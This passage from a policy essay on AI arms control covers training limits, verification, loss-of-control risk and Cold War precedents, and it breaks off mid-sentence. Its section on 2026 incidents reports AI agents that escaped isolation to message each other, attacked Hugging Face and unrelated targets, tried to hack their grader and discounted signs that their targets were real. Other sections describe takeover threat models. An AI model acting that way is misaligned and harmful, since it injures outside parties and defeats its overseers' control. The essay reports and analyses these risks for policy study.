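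Harsher punishment means that a lower chance of detection is enough to deter cheating. If getting caught is worth −100 instead of 5, a 45 percent chance of detection is enough even when cheating is worth 100. This is why Scher and colleagues' draft includes a clause allowing attacks on data centres. But the threat works only if the cheater believes it, and China or Russia may doubt that the United States would bomb a nuclear power to enforce a treaty.

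Several mediocre detection methods can also be effective in combination. If satellites, informers, chip sales records and electricity meters each had a 55 percent chance of exposing a secret project, and each failed independently, together they would have a 96 percent chance. But they may not fail independently, because a government that controls an isolated base can hide it from all four. Scher and colleagues concede that rivals may be unable to see inside military facilities, which is partly why they propose that members offer asylum to whistleblowers.

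Detection also has to come in time. Scher and colleagues estimate that 16 H100 chips would need two years to reach their 10^24 ceiling. At the same rate, a secret site with 1,000 chips could exceed that limit in about 12 days. They think intelligence agencies could probably find a data centre with 10,000 such chips, but they are unsure about one with 1,000. A violation large enough to frighten anyone would probably take much longer, since a run 100 times the ceiling would occupy the same 1,000 chips for more than three years.

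An agreement is possible even if breaking it could bring a decisive advantage. If detection were certain, a state would comply however large T was, as long as it preferred restraint to getting caught. But near-certain detection may require inspectors to see things that armed forces need to keep secret.

### What inspectors would learn

In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2020), the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman think this difficulty is the main reason states so seldom agree to limit arms. Inspectors must see enough of a state's forces to reassure its rival, but not so much that the rival learns how to defeat it. If such inspection is possible, the states can make a deal and save the cost of arming. If any inspection thorough enough to reassure the rival would reveal too much, the states arm, though both would be better off with a deal.

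Coe and Vaynman find evidence for this in Iraq after the 1991 Gulf War, among the great powers between the world wars, and between the superpowers during the Cold War. They estimate that these failures account for almost 40 percent of the world's arming over two centuries. Iraq had reason to fear inspectors. In 1999 American newspapers reported that United States intelligence had used the United Nations inspections to eavesdrop on Saddam Hussein's security services.

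A training limit could expose a country's secrets. The chip register in Scher and colleagues' draft would list the location, type and number of chips in every large cluster, so each armed force would know where to find the computers its rival would rely on in a war. Training data might reveal which messages an intelligence agency had intercepted, and training code might contain the methods that keep one country ahead. The draft bars inspectors from removing data, but they could still remember what they saw.

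Engineers may be able to reduce the conflict. With the methods of 2025, training required much faster connections between chips than inference did, so inspectors could hinder training by having slow cables installed, without reading anything on the chips. This is less reliable for newer methods, in which a model spends much of its training generating attempts at problems, much as it would during inference. Monitoring devices built into the chips could report what kind of work the chips were doing without revealing its content. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that devices able to resist a government's covert tampering would take two to five years to develop, though weaker ones might be ready in months. Until the resistant devices are ready, they think inspectors would need continuous physical access.

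If Coe and Vaynman are right, the obstacle may be inspection rather than military value. Two states could both consider AI decisive and want a limit, but still fail to agree because neither could let the other's inspectors in.

The history of test bans gives some support to both explanations, verification and military value. In early 1963 American negotiators wanted at least seven inspections a year to police a ban on all nuclear tests, the Soviet Union offered two or three, and they couldn't agree on a number. That summer they banned the tests they could detect from a distance and left out underground ones, which inspectors might have had to tell apart from earthquakes. A bomb was equally valuable whether it was tested underground or elsewhere, so verification explains where they drew the line. But the line also suited both armed forces, because they could go on improving their weapons with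 underground tests. And in 1952 American officials would not even explore a ban on testing hydrogen bombs, although it would have needed no inspectors.

Verification cannot make a state accept an agreement that it would dislike even if everyone obeyed it. In the numbers above, restraint was worth 10 and an open race 6. A leader confident of winning the race, or one who mainly wanted AI for use against weaker countries, might value the race at 15 and would then refuse even a perfectly verified agreement. Inspection can help persuade a leader who fears losing, but the more decisive AI seems, the more certain that leader must be that cheating would be detected. To get that certainty about its rival, a state must reveal more of its own secrets in return.

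So utility and verification are not always rival explanations. If engineers built monitors that exposed no secrets, researchers could distinguish the two, because a government that still refused a limit would show that it wanted the capability more than it feared its rival's.

### Counting chips instead of models

Dodge and Hochberg, two critics of AI arms control, reject the comparison with earlier treaties, calling it a category error to treat AI as a weapon that can be counted. The objection has some merit, because a missile sits in one place and does one job, while a trained model is a file that its owner can copy in minutes and use for almost anything. By mid-2025 developers had already trained between 50 and 100 models above Scher and colleagues' ceiling and had published the weights of many of them, so no inspector could find every copy.

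Supporters of a training limit can reply that they would count chips instead of models. Chips are physical, expensive and hard to make. The Taiwanese company TSMC manufactures about 90 percent of the most advanced ones, and one Dutch company, ASML, makes the machines that print their finest patterns. Similarly, nuclear inspectors track uranium and plutonium instead of trying to measure a government's ability to build a bomb.

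The reply works for the chips, but the AI capability that a chip can produce keeps rising. Scher and colleagues cite evidence that the computation needed to reach a given level of capability has fallen by about two-thirds each year. At that pace, five years from now 10^24 FLOP would achieve what takes about 2.4 × 10^26 FLOP today. The naval treaties' tonnage limits did not have this problem, because a ton of battleship remained the same measure throughout.

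Even explosive yield was hard to measure. In the 1980s American officials accused the Soviet Union of exceeding the 150-kiloton limit, partly because the rock under the Soviet test site transmits shock waves more strongly than the rock under Nevada, which made Soviet explosions look larger. In 1988 each country let the other's scientists measure an explosion at its own test site, which helped to settle the dispute. Arms control can work with an imperfect measure if both parties can correct it. Scher and colleagues' draft would allow officials to lower the training limit as algorithms improved, though the United States or China could veto a lasting change.

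Scher and colleagues also want to ban the research behind those improvements, and here the critics have a stronger case, because ideas are harder to count than chips. The draft would have American and Chinese officials interview researchers and keep track of where they work. That might have been feasible when the leading companies employed about 5,000 researchers, but it is less promising now that AI does a growing share of the research. A few people with access to strong models might do what once took a large team.

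Finke assumes no ban on research and expects AI to keep improving under the ceiling through better data and algorithms. States would not have to police ideas, but the agreement would only slow AI down. An armed force would give up much less to the same 10^24 ceiling under Finke's assumptions than under Scher and colleagues' draft.

### A cap or a renunciation?

Most parts of a training limit have some precedent. Governments have restricted dual-use materials, acted before a weapon was ready, set numerical ceilings below what countries already had, and admitted foreign inspectors to secret sites. A training limit differs from each of these measures in degree. But no great power has accepted all these measures at once for a technology that both its economy and its armed forces depend on. The closest attempt was the American plan of 1946 for an international authority over uranium, which the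 Soviet Union rejected.

For military AI as a whole, Scher and colleagues' draft is only a cap, because it would not require any armed force to delete a model. Central Command could go on using Claude to rank targets. But keeping an old capability makes an agreement a cap only if the old capability can do much the same job as the new one. The hydrogen bomb test ban that American officials considered in 1952 would also have left every atomic bomb in place, and they rightly saw it as a decision about whether to have a new kind of weapon.

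Whether training limits are unlike every earlier restraint depends on what advanced AI would add to existing models. If it would mostly do the same things faster, a state that keeps its existing models gives up an improvement. But if it could compress decades of weapons research into a few years, existing models would be no substitute, and the state would be giving up a new capability.

The answer also depends on when the limit is adopted. Scher and colleagues based their draft on the belief that the models of August 2025 did not obviously seem capable of advancing AI research much by themselves, so governments could leave them running. METR found that by late 2026 AI was already speeding up AI research at Anthropic. A ceiling adopted now would take less away from armed forces than one adopted in 2025, because it would leave them with much better models. It would also do less to prevent superintelligence,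 because the permitted models could help find a way around the ceiling. Scher and colleagues warned that governments would then have to control what existing models do as well as what developers train, which would require far more intrusive checks on military computers.

The Sanders–Casar bill already moves toward disarmament, since it bans possession of models with forbidden traits. Reason argues that it would outlaw current models, because its sponsors have said that today's AI can automate research and hack into computers, two of the forbidden traits. If the law bound the Pentagon, officials would have to give up models like Anthropic's Mythos. That would be unilateral disarmament until other countries agreed to match it.

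A freeze would also preserve countries' current ranking. The United States could keep its best unreleased models while the ceiling stopped China from training equivalents. China might therefore see itself in the same position as Japan in 1922, when the Washington Naval Treaty limited Japan to a smaller battle fleet than America's. American officials could object to giving up the chance to extend their lead. Each country would be trading a possible future advantage for protection against the other gaining one.

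Step 3 is therefore right about Scher and colleagues' draft, which would stop every signatory from building superintelligence for as long as the agreement held, possibly for decades. It is much weaker against the kind of agreement Finke describes, in which algorithms keep improving and any member can leave with its chips after four months. A government that thought AI decisive might accept those terms as a cap, but they would give it less protection against a rival preparing to leave.

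## If the builder cannot control it, what is it worth?

A leader who expects to win the race for advanced AI may refuse even a perfectly verified agreement. But winning adds to the winner's power only if the winner can control the system it has built, however capable that system is. If the major powers came to expect loss of control, meaning that an AI system acts against its builders' intentions and they cannot correct or stop it, they might not want to build advanced AI even if they thought it would be enormously powerful. Step 2 of the argument would then fail without anyone having shown that AI is weak.

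### The claim that every builder loses

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute take this furthest in their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They argue that engineers do not write an AI system's goals into it and cannot tell from its trained numbers what it will try to do. Training rewards good behavior in the situations the engineers thought to include, but a much more capable system will face very different ones. Yudkowsky and Soares therefore expect a superintelligence to end up with goals that nobody intended.

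Almost any goal is easier to reach if a system has more resources and nobody can switch it off. People who fear superintelligence therefore expect it to take what humans need to live, and to succeed because it can outthink humans. Its builders would not get a second try. An American superintelligence would kill Americans as surely as a Chinese one would, so a general who believed this would have no reason to build one first.

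Much depends on whether engineers can learn enough from weaker systems to control stronger ones. Optimists expect to find and fix faults along the way, as engineers do with aircraft. Yudkowsky and Soares answer that testing a system while it is too weak to escape its builders cannot reveal how it would behave once it could escape. Nobody has built a superintelligence, so no experiment has settled the matter.

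If every leader agreed with Yudkowsky and Soares that the builder could not control the AI, governments would hardly need a treaty. Yet Yudkowsky wrote in 2023, in an article that Katzke and Futerman quote, that countries should be willing to destroy a rogue data centre by airstrike. Such threats are needed to deter leaders who still think they could control it.

### The Manhattan trap

Katzke and Futerman accept two assumptions made by people who want the United States to race, and argue that these assumptions make racing self-defeating. One is that the first state with superintelligence would gain a decisive military advantage. The other is that states understand this and care above all about their own survival. Katzke and Futerman take no position on how likely loss of control is.

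A rival that understood what superintelligence means would see the project as a threat to its existence and might attack before it was finished. The racing state is safe from attack only if its rivals do not understand this, cannot see the project, or expect to win themselves. If they do not understand it, there is no race. They would probably notice a project that needed enormous data centres. If they expect to win, the race is close and the leader has no time to spare for safety. If spies can steal the work, the rival keeps up, but preventing the theft gives the rival more reason to attack.

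The same assumptions increase the danger of losing control. A system able to overwhelm a great power's armed forces could also overwhelm those of the state that built it, so losing control of it would be as bad as a military defeat. Losing control would also be more likely, because AI gives a decisive advantage only if it improves too fast for rivals to keep up, and that leaves engineers little time to adapt methods of control that worked on weaker systems. A race also draws money and researchers away from work on control.

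Even a system its builder could control could defeat the purpose of building it. Whoever commanded it, perhaps one company or a few officials, would have the same advantage over fellow citizens as over foreign armies, and could stage a coup. So an American government that raced to build the system to protect democracy might lose democracy at home.

The argument about severity is hard to reject because it follows almost directly from what "decisive" means. The argument about likelihood is less certain, because fast progress might also produce better tools for control. The trap also applies only to people who expect the strongest kind of advantage. A government that wanted AI that could win a war over Taiwan would not need a system that could defeat every army on Earth, and could think the risk much smaller.

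Katzke and Futerman give an example in which two states get 10 each if both hold back and 1 each if both build. If only one builds, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. With these numbers, a state should hold back if it sees more than an 11 percent chance that its rival will too, so the two would need very little trust. But the result depends on assuming that being the only one to hold back is hardly worse than both building. If that outcome were worth −20 instead of 0, a state would need to be 72 percent sure of its rival. Most defense ministries would probably choose a number closer to −20.

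### How much risk would be enough?

Loss of control can be added to the calculation about cheating on a treaty. There, restraint was worth 10 to a state, getting caught was worth 5, and successfully breaking out with a decisive weapon was worth 100. Now suppose that a successful breakout is worth 100 only if the state controls what it builds, and −100 if it does not. If p is the probability of losing control, the expected value of breaking out undetected is

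100(1 − p) − 100p = 100 − 200p.

At p = 45 percent this equals 10, the value of restraint. Above that, the state does better to comply even if nobody inspects it. Below it, inspectors still have to deter cheating, and they need a (90 − 200p) / (95 − 200p) chance of detecting it.

| Probability of losing control | Value of an undetected breakout | Chance of detection needed |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 95% |
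| 10% | 80 | 93% |
| 20% | 60 | 91% |
| 30% | 40 | 86% |
| 40% | 20 | 67% |
| 45% | 10 | None |

A leader who puts the chance of catastrophe at one in five is nearly as tempted to cheat as one who sees no danger. Inspectors' work gets much easier only when the leader thinks the chance is close to one in two.

The threshold also depends on how bad the leader thinks losing control would be. The figure of −100 makes losing control exactly as bad as victory is good. If the leader puts it at −1,000 because it could mean human extinction, a risk of just over 8 percent makes restraint the better choice.

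Governments may pursue an AI system even if they might lose control of it. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) recalls the Cold War slogan "Better dead than Red" and warns that officials might accept a double-digit risk of losing control if the alternative was to fall behind. It contrasts this with the Manhattan Project, where some scientists feared that the first atomic explosion might ignite the atmosphere. The physicist Arthur Compton set the acceptable risk at three in a million, and the test went ahead because calculations put the risk below that. Germany had already surrendered by then, so the United States had less to lose by being cautious than a country in a close race would.

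Fear of losing control also does not make a rival's breakout less frightening, because the rival would dominate if it kept control and everyone would suffer if it did not. A government that would never cheat could therefore still insist on inspecting its rival.

### The incidents of 2026

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of AI agents when many of them attacked a real company, Hugging Face, which hosts AI models for other developers. METR investigated and found that about 1,200 agents that should have been isolated had exchanged messages, and that about 700 had joined the attack. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Dario Amodei (2026) writes that the agents attacked targets unrelated to their task and tried to hack the system that graded them. Amodei runs Anthropic, which competes with OpenAI, but he adds that similar, less severe incidents have happened across the industry,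 including at Anthropic. There, a configuration error had connected models to the internet during tests, and the company found that the models had discounted evidence that the systems they were entering were real.

The agents acted against their builders' intentions, but the companies could still shut them down, so this was not yet loss of control. The economic damage was small. The incidents show that p is above zero for current methods, and that the problem is not confined to one careless company. Amodei worries that within six to twelve months a more capable but equally misaligned swarm could take over the entire internet with a lasting network of infected computers, which he thinks might cost hundreds of billions of dollars. He made this forecast while arguing for a slowdown, though he also profits from selling the technology.

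The incidents show that AI agents can break into well-run companies without human direction, which is a valuable skill in war. But the agents also chose their own targets, and a commander who cannot aim or stop an attack risks hitting an ally or starting a second war. Advanced AI looks most useful to armed forces in cyber operations, which is also where its builders have most visibly failed to direct it.

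### Reasons to build it anyway

Nobody knows p, and informed people disagree widely about it. Hendrycks and colleagues think losing control is "highly likely" if a state lets AI improve itself at full speed with existing safeguards. *Pace the Frontier, Own the Referee* (Trent 2026) reports that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment research at Anthropic, put the chance that AI kills everyone within ten years above 10 percent. That forecast is alarming, but a p of 10 percent lowers the required chance of detection in the table above by only two points. A president who wants to build can also find respectable experts with lower estimates.

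The probability may depend on who is building. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, rejects the idea that the odds are fixed. He thinks careful training, tools for looking inside models, and a willingness to hold models back can make the risks very small, and says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise. A government can reason the same way about its own program. It might put its own risk at 5 percent and its rival's at 60 percent, and conclude that it should be the one to build.

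The United States and China each see the other as the problem, according to ABC News' *A global AI safety strategy depends on US-China cooperation* (2026), but they cannot both be the safer builder. The Pentagon's record only weakly supports American confidence, given Hegseth's preference for speed and the vacancies Oliverio reported in the AI oversight office. That office does not train models, however, so its vacancies are weak evidence of how carefully American companies train them.

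A reckless rival can also be a reason to hurry. Katzke and Futerman imagine that the United States sees a 10 percent chance of losing control if it builds superintelligence, and a 20 percent chance that China will build it if the United States does not. The United States considers Chinese dominance just as bad as an uncontrolled AI, so it takes the smaller risk and builds, despite the danger to everyone. An agreement that cut the chance of Chinese development to 5 percent would reverse the decision. The decision would also reverse if cutting corners to build faster raised the American risk to 25 percent. The example assumes that building first would stop China, which requires the United States to use its new power quickly and successfully.

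Amodei applies similar reasoning to a slowdown. He thinks an extra year or two of research before AI reaches critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the danger. But in a passage quoted in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026), he writes that democracies can slow down only by as much as they lead, because otherwise Chinese projects would pull ahead. Epoch estimated that lead at about seven months on average. If both figures are roughly right, the democracies cannot gain the time he wants without China's cooperation.

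Less advanced AI is useful to militaries whether or not superintelligence can be controlled. Kane and Chaudhry describe how Central Command used Claude to rank targets in Iran, and a general could want more of that without believing that anyone could control a superintelligence. This could make a treaty easier, because a state that gave up only AI beyond the dangerous level would lose nothing it could safely use. But nobody knows where that level is, so a government that approved a series of modest, useful improvements might learn where it was only after passing it.

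There may be no clear moment when control is lost. Hendrycks and colleagues describe armed forces that hand over one decision after another because a force without AI would lose. Each step saves time or money, but eventually people can no longer run the system without the machines. In that case, AI would look increasingly useful to the generals up to the point where they could not take back command.

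### If rivals would wreck the project

Rivals may also destroy the prize. Hendrycks and colleagues argue that no great power would let another build superintelligence undisturbed, because the system would endanger it whether or not the builder kept control. They call the resulting standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the mutual assured destruction of the Cold War. In their view, a state would not try for dominance because it would expect its rivals to spy on the project, then tamper with the training, attack the data centre's computers or power supply, and, as a last resort, bomb the data centre.

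They think this standoff is already the default, because data centres are easy to damage and hard to protect. Building one deep underground would take three to five times as long and bring the cost of a project to several hundred billion dollars, and insiders and hackers could still get in. But they want governments to maintain the standoff deliberately. Each government should make clear what it would attack and in what order, build data centres far from cities, and agree not to fortify them, much as the superpowers agreed to limit missile defences in 1972. Governments would also let each other inspect their data centres, so that none was bombed when it was only serving consumers.

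Sabotage would then lower the value of a breakout, just as inspection would. With a 10 percent risk of losing control, an undisturbed attempt was worth 80. If successful sabotage left the builder at −20, counting the wasted money and perhaps some fighting, rivals would need a 70 percent chance of success to make restraint the builder's better choice.

A rival would find it hard to know when to attack. A missile launch is unmistakable, but AI improves gradually, so the rival would have to decide when ordinary progress had become a bid for dominance. Even METR's staff, working inside Anthropic with the company's help, could give only a wide range for how much Anthropic's progress had sped up. Foreign spies would usually see less, so the rival might act too late or attack a harmless project.

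Rivals may also not believe the threat. Under mutual assured destruction, a government retaliates after an attack has ruined its country. Here it would have to strike first, in peacetime, at a nuclear power that had not attacked anyone. Quiet sabotage is less dangerous, but it might only delay a project whose owner kept copies of its work in several places. The threat could push states to hide their projects or finish them faster. Katzke and Futerman expect similar attacks but count them among the dangers of a race, because a limited strike could lead to a great-power war.

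Hendrycks and colleagues reject a voluntary moratorium because armed forces want the dangerous capabilities it would forbid, and because nobody could verify it. The first reason is close to step 4 of the argument. The second is hard to reconcile with their own proposal, which relies on sabotage. If a government can see a rival's project well enough to know when to sabotage it, it can probably also check whether the rival is complying with a treaty. Sabotage adds a penalty, but Scher and colleagues' draft treaty already allows for one.

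### The calls to slow down

On 12 September 2026 Amodei published his essay calling for AI companies to improve their models more slowly, though not to stop training them. Berkowitz reports that Elon Musk, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis had publicly agreed within nine hours. Amodei's reasons were the Hugging Face attack and the speed at which AI was helping to build better AI. He wanted independent evaluators to work inside companies, then companies in democratic countries to agree on limits, and finally an attempt to coordinate with authoritarian governments.

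Critics doubted the companies' motives. Trent thought a slowdown would protect the leading firms from competitors. David Sacks, a former Trump official, dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government. He and others also argued that a pause would let adversaries catch up. The suspicion is reasonable, but the incidents happened whether or not the executives also hoped to profit from new rules.

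Altman said an American agreement with China could fit on one page, but the two governments had found it hard even to arrange a meeting. According to *Deep mutual distrust will scupper US-China co-operation on AI* (2026), they had held no official talks on AI since 2024. American officials had hoped for at least one round of talks before Xi's visit to the United States that month, but AI ended up on the same agenda as trade.

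Trump rejected a slowdown within two days (Stanciuc, 2026, *Trump rejects AI slowdown days after CEOs called for it*). On 29 September he and six AI companies signed a voluntary accord on internal controls, audits and oversight by company boards (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summed up the terms as pressing ahead, projecting optimism and letting the companies police themselves. The White House also took steps toward a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents.

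These measures suggest that American officials accept that AI can cause accidents, but treat this as a problem for companies and diplomats to manage. Nixon cited uncontrollable consequences when he gave up biological weapons, but his advisers had already concluded that the weapons were of little use. No defense official in Washington or Beijing is known to have said that the 2026 incidents made AI less valuable to the armed forces. Some may think so in private, and the *Qiushi* essay shows that some people in the Chinese Communist Party take the danger seriously. But Graham reported that the Pentagon's top AI officer called a slowdown "unilateral disarmament", which suggests that the officer still considers AI valuable to the military.

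## What evidence could change the belief

Governments have sometimes changed their minds about the value of an unfinished weapon. In the 1980s Soviet leaders feared an American missile defense that nobody had built, and refused to cut their nuclear missiles unless the United States limited that defense. Within months they agreed to some of the cuts anyway.

### The missile shield

President Reagan announced the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), which critics called Star Wars, in March 1983. He hoped to make Soviet nuclear missiles useless, and one early idea was to put hundreds of lasers in orbit to burn holes in the missiles as they climbed. In *Sakharov, Gorbachev, and nuclear reductions*, the American physicist von Hippel (2017) describes Moscow's fear that the United States might strike first, destroy most Soviet missiles on the ground, and use the shield to stop the few that survived,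 which even an imperfect shield might be able to do.

*The strategic offense initiative?*, by the historian Westwick (2008), shows that Soviet officials also worried that the lasers could attack targets on the ground. In 1985 two American analysts calculated that lasers powerful enough for missile defense could burn a city within minutes. A panel of physicists told the State Department the next year that such weapons were feasible but much less effective than nuclear missiles, so American officials did not take the fear very seriously. Gorbachev did, and he wrote to Reagan that governments judge a weapon by its capabilities, whatever its owner says it is for.

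This dispute caused the Reykjavik talks to fail in October 1986. Gorbachev had offered to halve long-range nuclear forces, but only if the United States kept its missile defense work within the 1972 treaty for ten years. Disagreement over a defense that had not been built thus blocked deep cuts in existing weapons. On 28 February 1987, Gorbachev announced that he would negotiate over intermediate-range missiles separately, which led to the December 1987 treaty eliminating them.

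### How much the scientists mattered

Soviet scientists had doubted SDI from the start. Soon after Reagan's speech, the physicist Evgeny Velikhov chaired an official commission on laser and particle-beam weapons. Podvig's *Did Star Wars Help End the Cold War?*, which draws on the papers of a senior Soviet defense official, reports that the commission thought prototypes were unlikely before about 2000. Scientists also pointed out that Soviet engineers could defeat a shield with decoys, spinning missiles and faster-burning rockets. Gorbachev later said that a system to counter SDI would cost a tenth of what the Americans were investing.

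Two weeks before the change of policy, Andrei Sakharov, recently returned from internal exile, told a forum in Moscow that the Soviet Union should stop making nuclear cuts depend on SDI. Von Hippel, who helped organize the forum and presented Sakharov's recommendations to Gorbachev, thinks the speech helped make the change possible. Gorbachev wrote that the forum had impressed him and that he discussed it with the Politburo, the Communist Party's ruling committee, before the decision.

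The timing suggests that scientific advice was not enough to change the Soviet position. In July 1985, the government approved two large programs of its own for missile defenses and space weapons, despite Velikhov's skeptical findings. Savranskaya and Blanton (2006) note in *The Reykjavik File* that Gorbachev's scientists had told him before Reykjavik that the Soviet Union could counter SDI cheaply. He let the talks fail anyway. The detailed plans for countermeasures reached the Soviet Defense Council only in July 1987, five months after he had changed his position.

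Politics explains the timing better. On 25 February 1987, Gorbachev's adviser Alexander Yakovlev argued in a memo that Gorbachev needed a separate agreement on intermediate-range missiles soon if he wanted a treaty on long-range weapons while Reagan was still president. The Politburo agreed the next day. Savranskaya and Blanton give the scientists some credit in *The Nuclear Abolition Package of 1986 and the Soviet Road to INF*, but think the trust built at two summits may have mattered more. Zubok writes in *Gorbachev's Nuclear Learning* that Gorbachev had little wish to learn more about nuclear strategy than he needed to.

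Soviet fear of SDI also persisted after 1987. Westwick points out that Moscow kept linking SDI to cuts in long-range missiles until 1989. By then the United States had reduced its commitment to SDI and turned from beam weapons to small interceptor rockets, which could not attack the ground.

The advice probably made the change possible without causing it. Gorbachev could hardly have separated the two issues if he had believed that SDI would soon disarm his country. Podvig thinks the countermeasure plans then gave Soviet leaders the confidence to pursue larger cuts. In 1987, though, they gave up only largely redundant missiles.

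The Soviet armed forces never fully accepted the treaty. It covered the Oka, a new missile that engineers had tested only to 400 kilometres, less than the treaty's lower limit of 500. Gorbachev conceded the Oka in a meeting with the American Secretary of State, and brought in the chief of his General Staff only after they had finished discussing it. The defense minister called the concession a "state crime". Gorbachev replaced him in May, after a West German flew a small plane through Soviet air defenses and landed beside Red Square. A leader who changes his mind may therefore still have to overrule or replace the people who run the weapons.

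### Why outside advice worked faster in 1969

Nixon's six-month review of biological weapons relied on advisers outside the Army, which ran the program, and General Wheeler had to answer them in front of the president. In Moscow, officials who oversaw the arms industry had set up the commission that doubted the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), and the industry wanted to match the American program. Podvig found that leaders who worried about a race in missile defenses had no alternative plan to offer in 1985.

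The Soviet Union also risked more by trusting Velikhov on SDI than the United States did by trusting Nixon's advisers on biological weapons. If Velikhov was wrong, the Soviet Union might lose the use of its nuclear arsenal, while the United States would still have its own even if Nixon's advisers were wrong. Advanced AI is more like SDI than like biological weapons, so a few skeptical experts are unlikely to settle the matter.

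Even an armed force's own studies can take years to affect policy. Soviet war plans called for advances of 150 kilometres a day across Europe. Studies by the General Staff in 1968 and 1972 found that troops could not cover even 50 a day on a nuclear battlefield, and that most would die of radiation poisoning. Planners privately concluded that nobody could win such a war, but the Communist Party's doctrine required official plans to end in victory. This conclusion had little influence on policy until Gorbachev took power in 1985.

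### What to look for with AI

A government's interest in advanced AI rests on several beliefs, and different evidence bears on each.

| Belief | Possible evidence | Who could produce it | Would it be secret? | What would count against restraint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A lead would be decisive | Trials of AI against submarines; how quickly rivals catch up | Navies and weapons laboratories; independent evaluators | Trials, yes; scores of public models, no | AI finds nearly every submarine, or a lead grows from months to years |
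| The builder could control it | Repeated attempts to correct faulty models | AI companies, evaluators, government institutes | Partly | Corrections keep working as models improve |
| Nothing else does the job | Exercises with and without the newest models | Armed forces and intelligence agencies | Mostly | Older forces and defenses fail without the newest models |
| The rival is racing or would cheat | Chip orders, electricity use, spying | Intelligence agencies, chip sellers, satellite companies | Partly | A large hidden project |

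It is hard to test whether AI would be militarily decisive while nobody has said which weapon would settle the war. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) still lists which weapon that would be, and how capable the AI would have to be, as open research questions. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) collects candidates from people who expect a decisive advantage, including cyberattacks that disable an enemy's ability to retaliate and machines that make battlefield information untrustworthy.

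Submarines allow a more definite test, in which a navy hides its own and another team tries to find them with AI. The team would need 59 successes in a row to be 95 percent confident that it could find at least 95 percent of submarines. Even with a 95 percent success rate, it would have about a 40 percent chance of missing at least one of ten. Four misses in the first 20 trials would make such a high rate very unlikely. Showing that AI cannot reliably disarm a nuclear power is therefore much easier than showing that it can, though a rival's submarines may be quieter than the navy's own.

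Outsiders would probably never learn whether a navy could find all of its rival's submarines. If it could, it would keep this secret so that the rival would not start moving them. A navy that failed might want to reassure the rival, but it would have to reveal the limits of its sensors, and the rival might suspect a trick.

Anyone can measure how quickly rivals' public models catch up, but comparing the best unreleased models would require access to companies in both countries. If the gap widened, the leading government would be less willing to stop, while the other might want a limit more than before.

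### What war games can show

RAND, an American research organization, has run the largest known series of war games about artificial general intelligence (AGI). Girven, who works on the project, reports a total of 52 runs across nine scenarios by October 2025, in two-hour sessions totaling more than 1,400 player hours. That is about 13 players a session.

*Infinite Potential—Insights from the Two Moonshots Scenario* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes the most relevant game. In six runs, players acted as senior officials advising the president. They first read intelligence reports that China would spend $200 billion to reach AGI within 12 months. Then an American company announced that it had reached AGI and asked the government for help.

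Players who thought the first country to reach AGI would gain a lasting advantage wanted a more aggressive response, even if it meant bypassing the usual procedures. Those who worried more about safety were willing to give up some of the American lead for an understanding with China. The players also wanted the government to be able to find out quickly whether such an advantage was real.

The game shows how a belief about AI can affect policy, but not whether the belief is true, because the designers decide what AI can do in the scenario. A better test would be to play the same war twice, giving one country advanced AI only the second time and letting its enemy adapt. If that country won only when the designers assumed its AI could find every submarine, they would know to test that assumption at sea.

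Other RAND games deal with accidents and misuse. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes a game, run four times, in which players faced a cyberattack by rogue AI agents. *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes three exercises in Germany, the Netherlands and France, each with 15 to 20 senior officials playing cabinet ministers. These games can test how a government would respond to a loss of control, but not how likely one is.

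*Infinite Potential—Insights from the Viral Uplift Scenario* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) reports evidence against restraint from ten exercises about viruses made with AI, with 119 participants. According to ThinkTankWeekly's summary of the same title (2026), the exercises suggested that containing advanced AI was probably infeasible, and participants preferred to prepare medicines and better ways to detect threats. But they were responding to a crisis that AI had already helped to cause, not judging whether an earlier limit on training could have prevented it.

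Researchers can also have AI models play the leaders, which makes it practical to repeat a game many times. *AI Arms and Influence* (2026) did this with nuclear crises between fictional states. It reports that models differed systematically and that the framing of a scenario affected how they behaved. If changing the model or the wording changes the outcome, such games are weak evidence of what human leaders would do.

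### Control, substitutes and the rival

AI companies and outside evaluators are best placed to test whether advanced AI can be controlled. One team could train a hidden fault into a model, a second could try to remove it, and a third could check whether it was gone. If the fault could still be removed as models got stronger, governments would have more reason to think they could use what they built. Advanced AI would look less valuable to them if removal kept failing despite serious effort. Even a long run of successes on weaker systems would not reassure Yudkowsky and Soares.

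A government can look for substitutes for the newest AI models by asking how well its forces would manage without them. After Reykjavik, the American Joint Chiefs of Staff told the White House that eliminating ballistic missiles would require large increases in conventional military spending. This was evidence against eliminating the missiles, though it came from the services that owned them. The Pentagon could give one team the latest AI model and another an older model with more analysts, and have both defend the same network. If the second team did as well, the latest model would be unnecessary for that job. If only the newest AI could stop attacks by other AI, a ceiling on training would look much more dangerous.

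Evidence about a rival's conduct is often ambiguous. In January 2025, the *AGI Memo* from SCSP, an American think tank, counted at least two Chinese national programs that openly aimed at AGI. But one of them was dedicated to making AGI safe and controllable, and the existence of two such programs is weak evidence about China's military plans. Rendall and colleagues describe a common belief in the United States that a race has already begun, and someone who holds that belief will probably take both programs as proof of it.

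A rival's fear can also make a weapon look more valuable. In *National Security Decision Directive 260*, reprinted by the U.S. State Department, Reagan complained that the Soviet package at Reykjavik focused on killing SDI. Westwick thinks Moscow's fixation strengthened the American bargaining position. If Beijing pleaded for a limit on AI, some American officials might conclude that their lead was worth keeping.

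### How far belief must move

The earlier compliance formula can show how much evidence would be enough. It used invented values of 10 for restraint, 5 for getting caught cheating, and 12 or 100 for cheating successfully, depending on whether the weapon was marginal or decisive. Let d be the chance, in a government's opinion, that a lead in AI would be decisive. The expected prize for successful cheating is then

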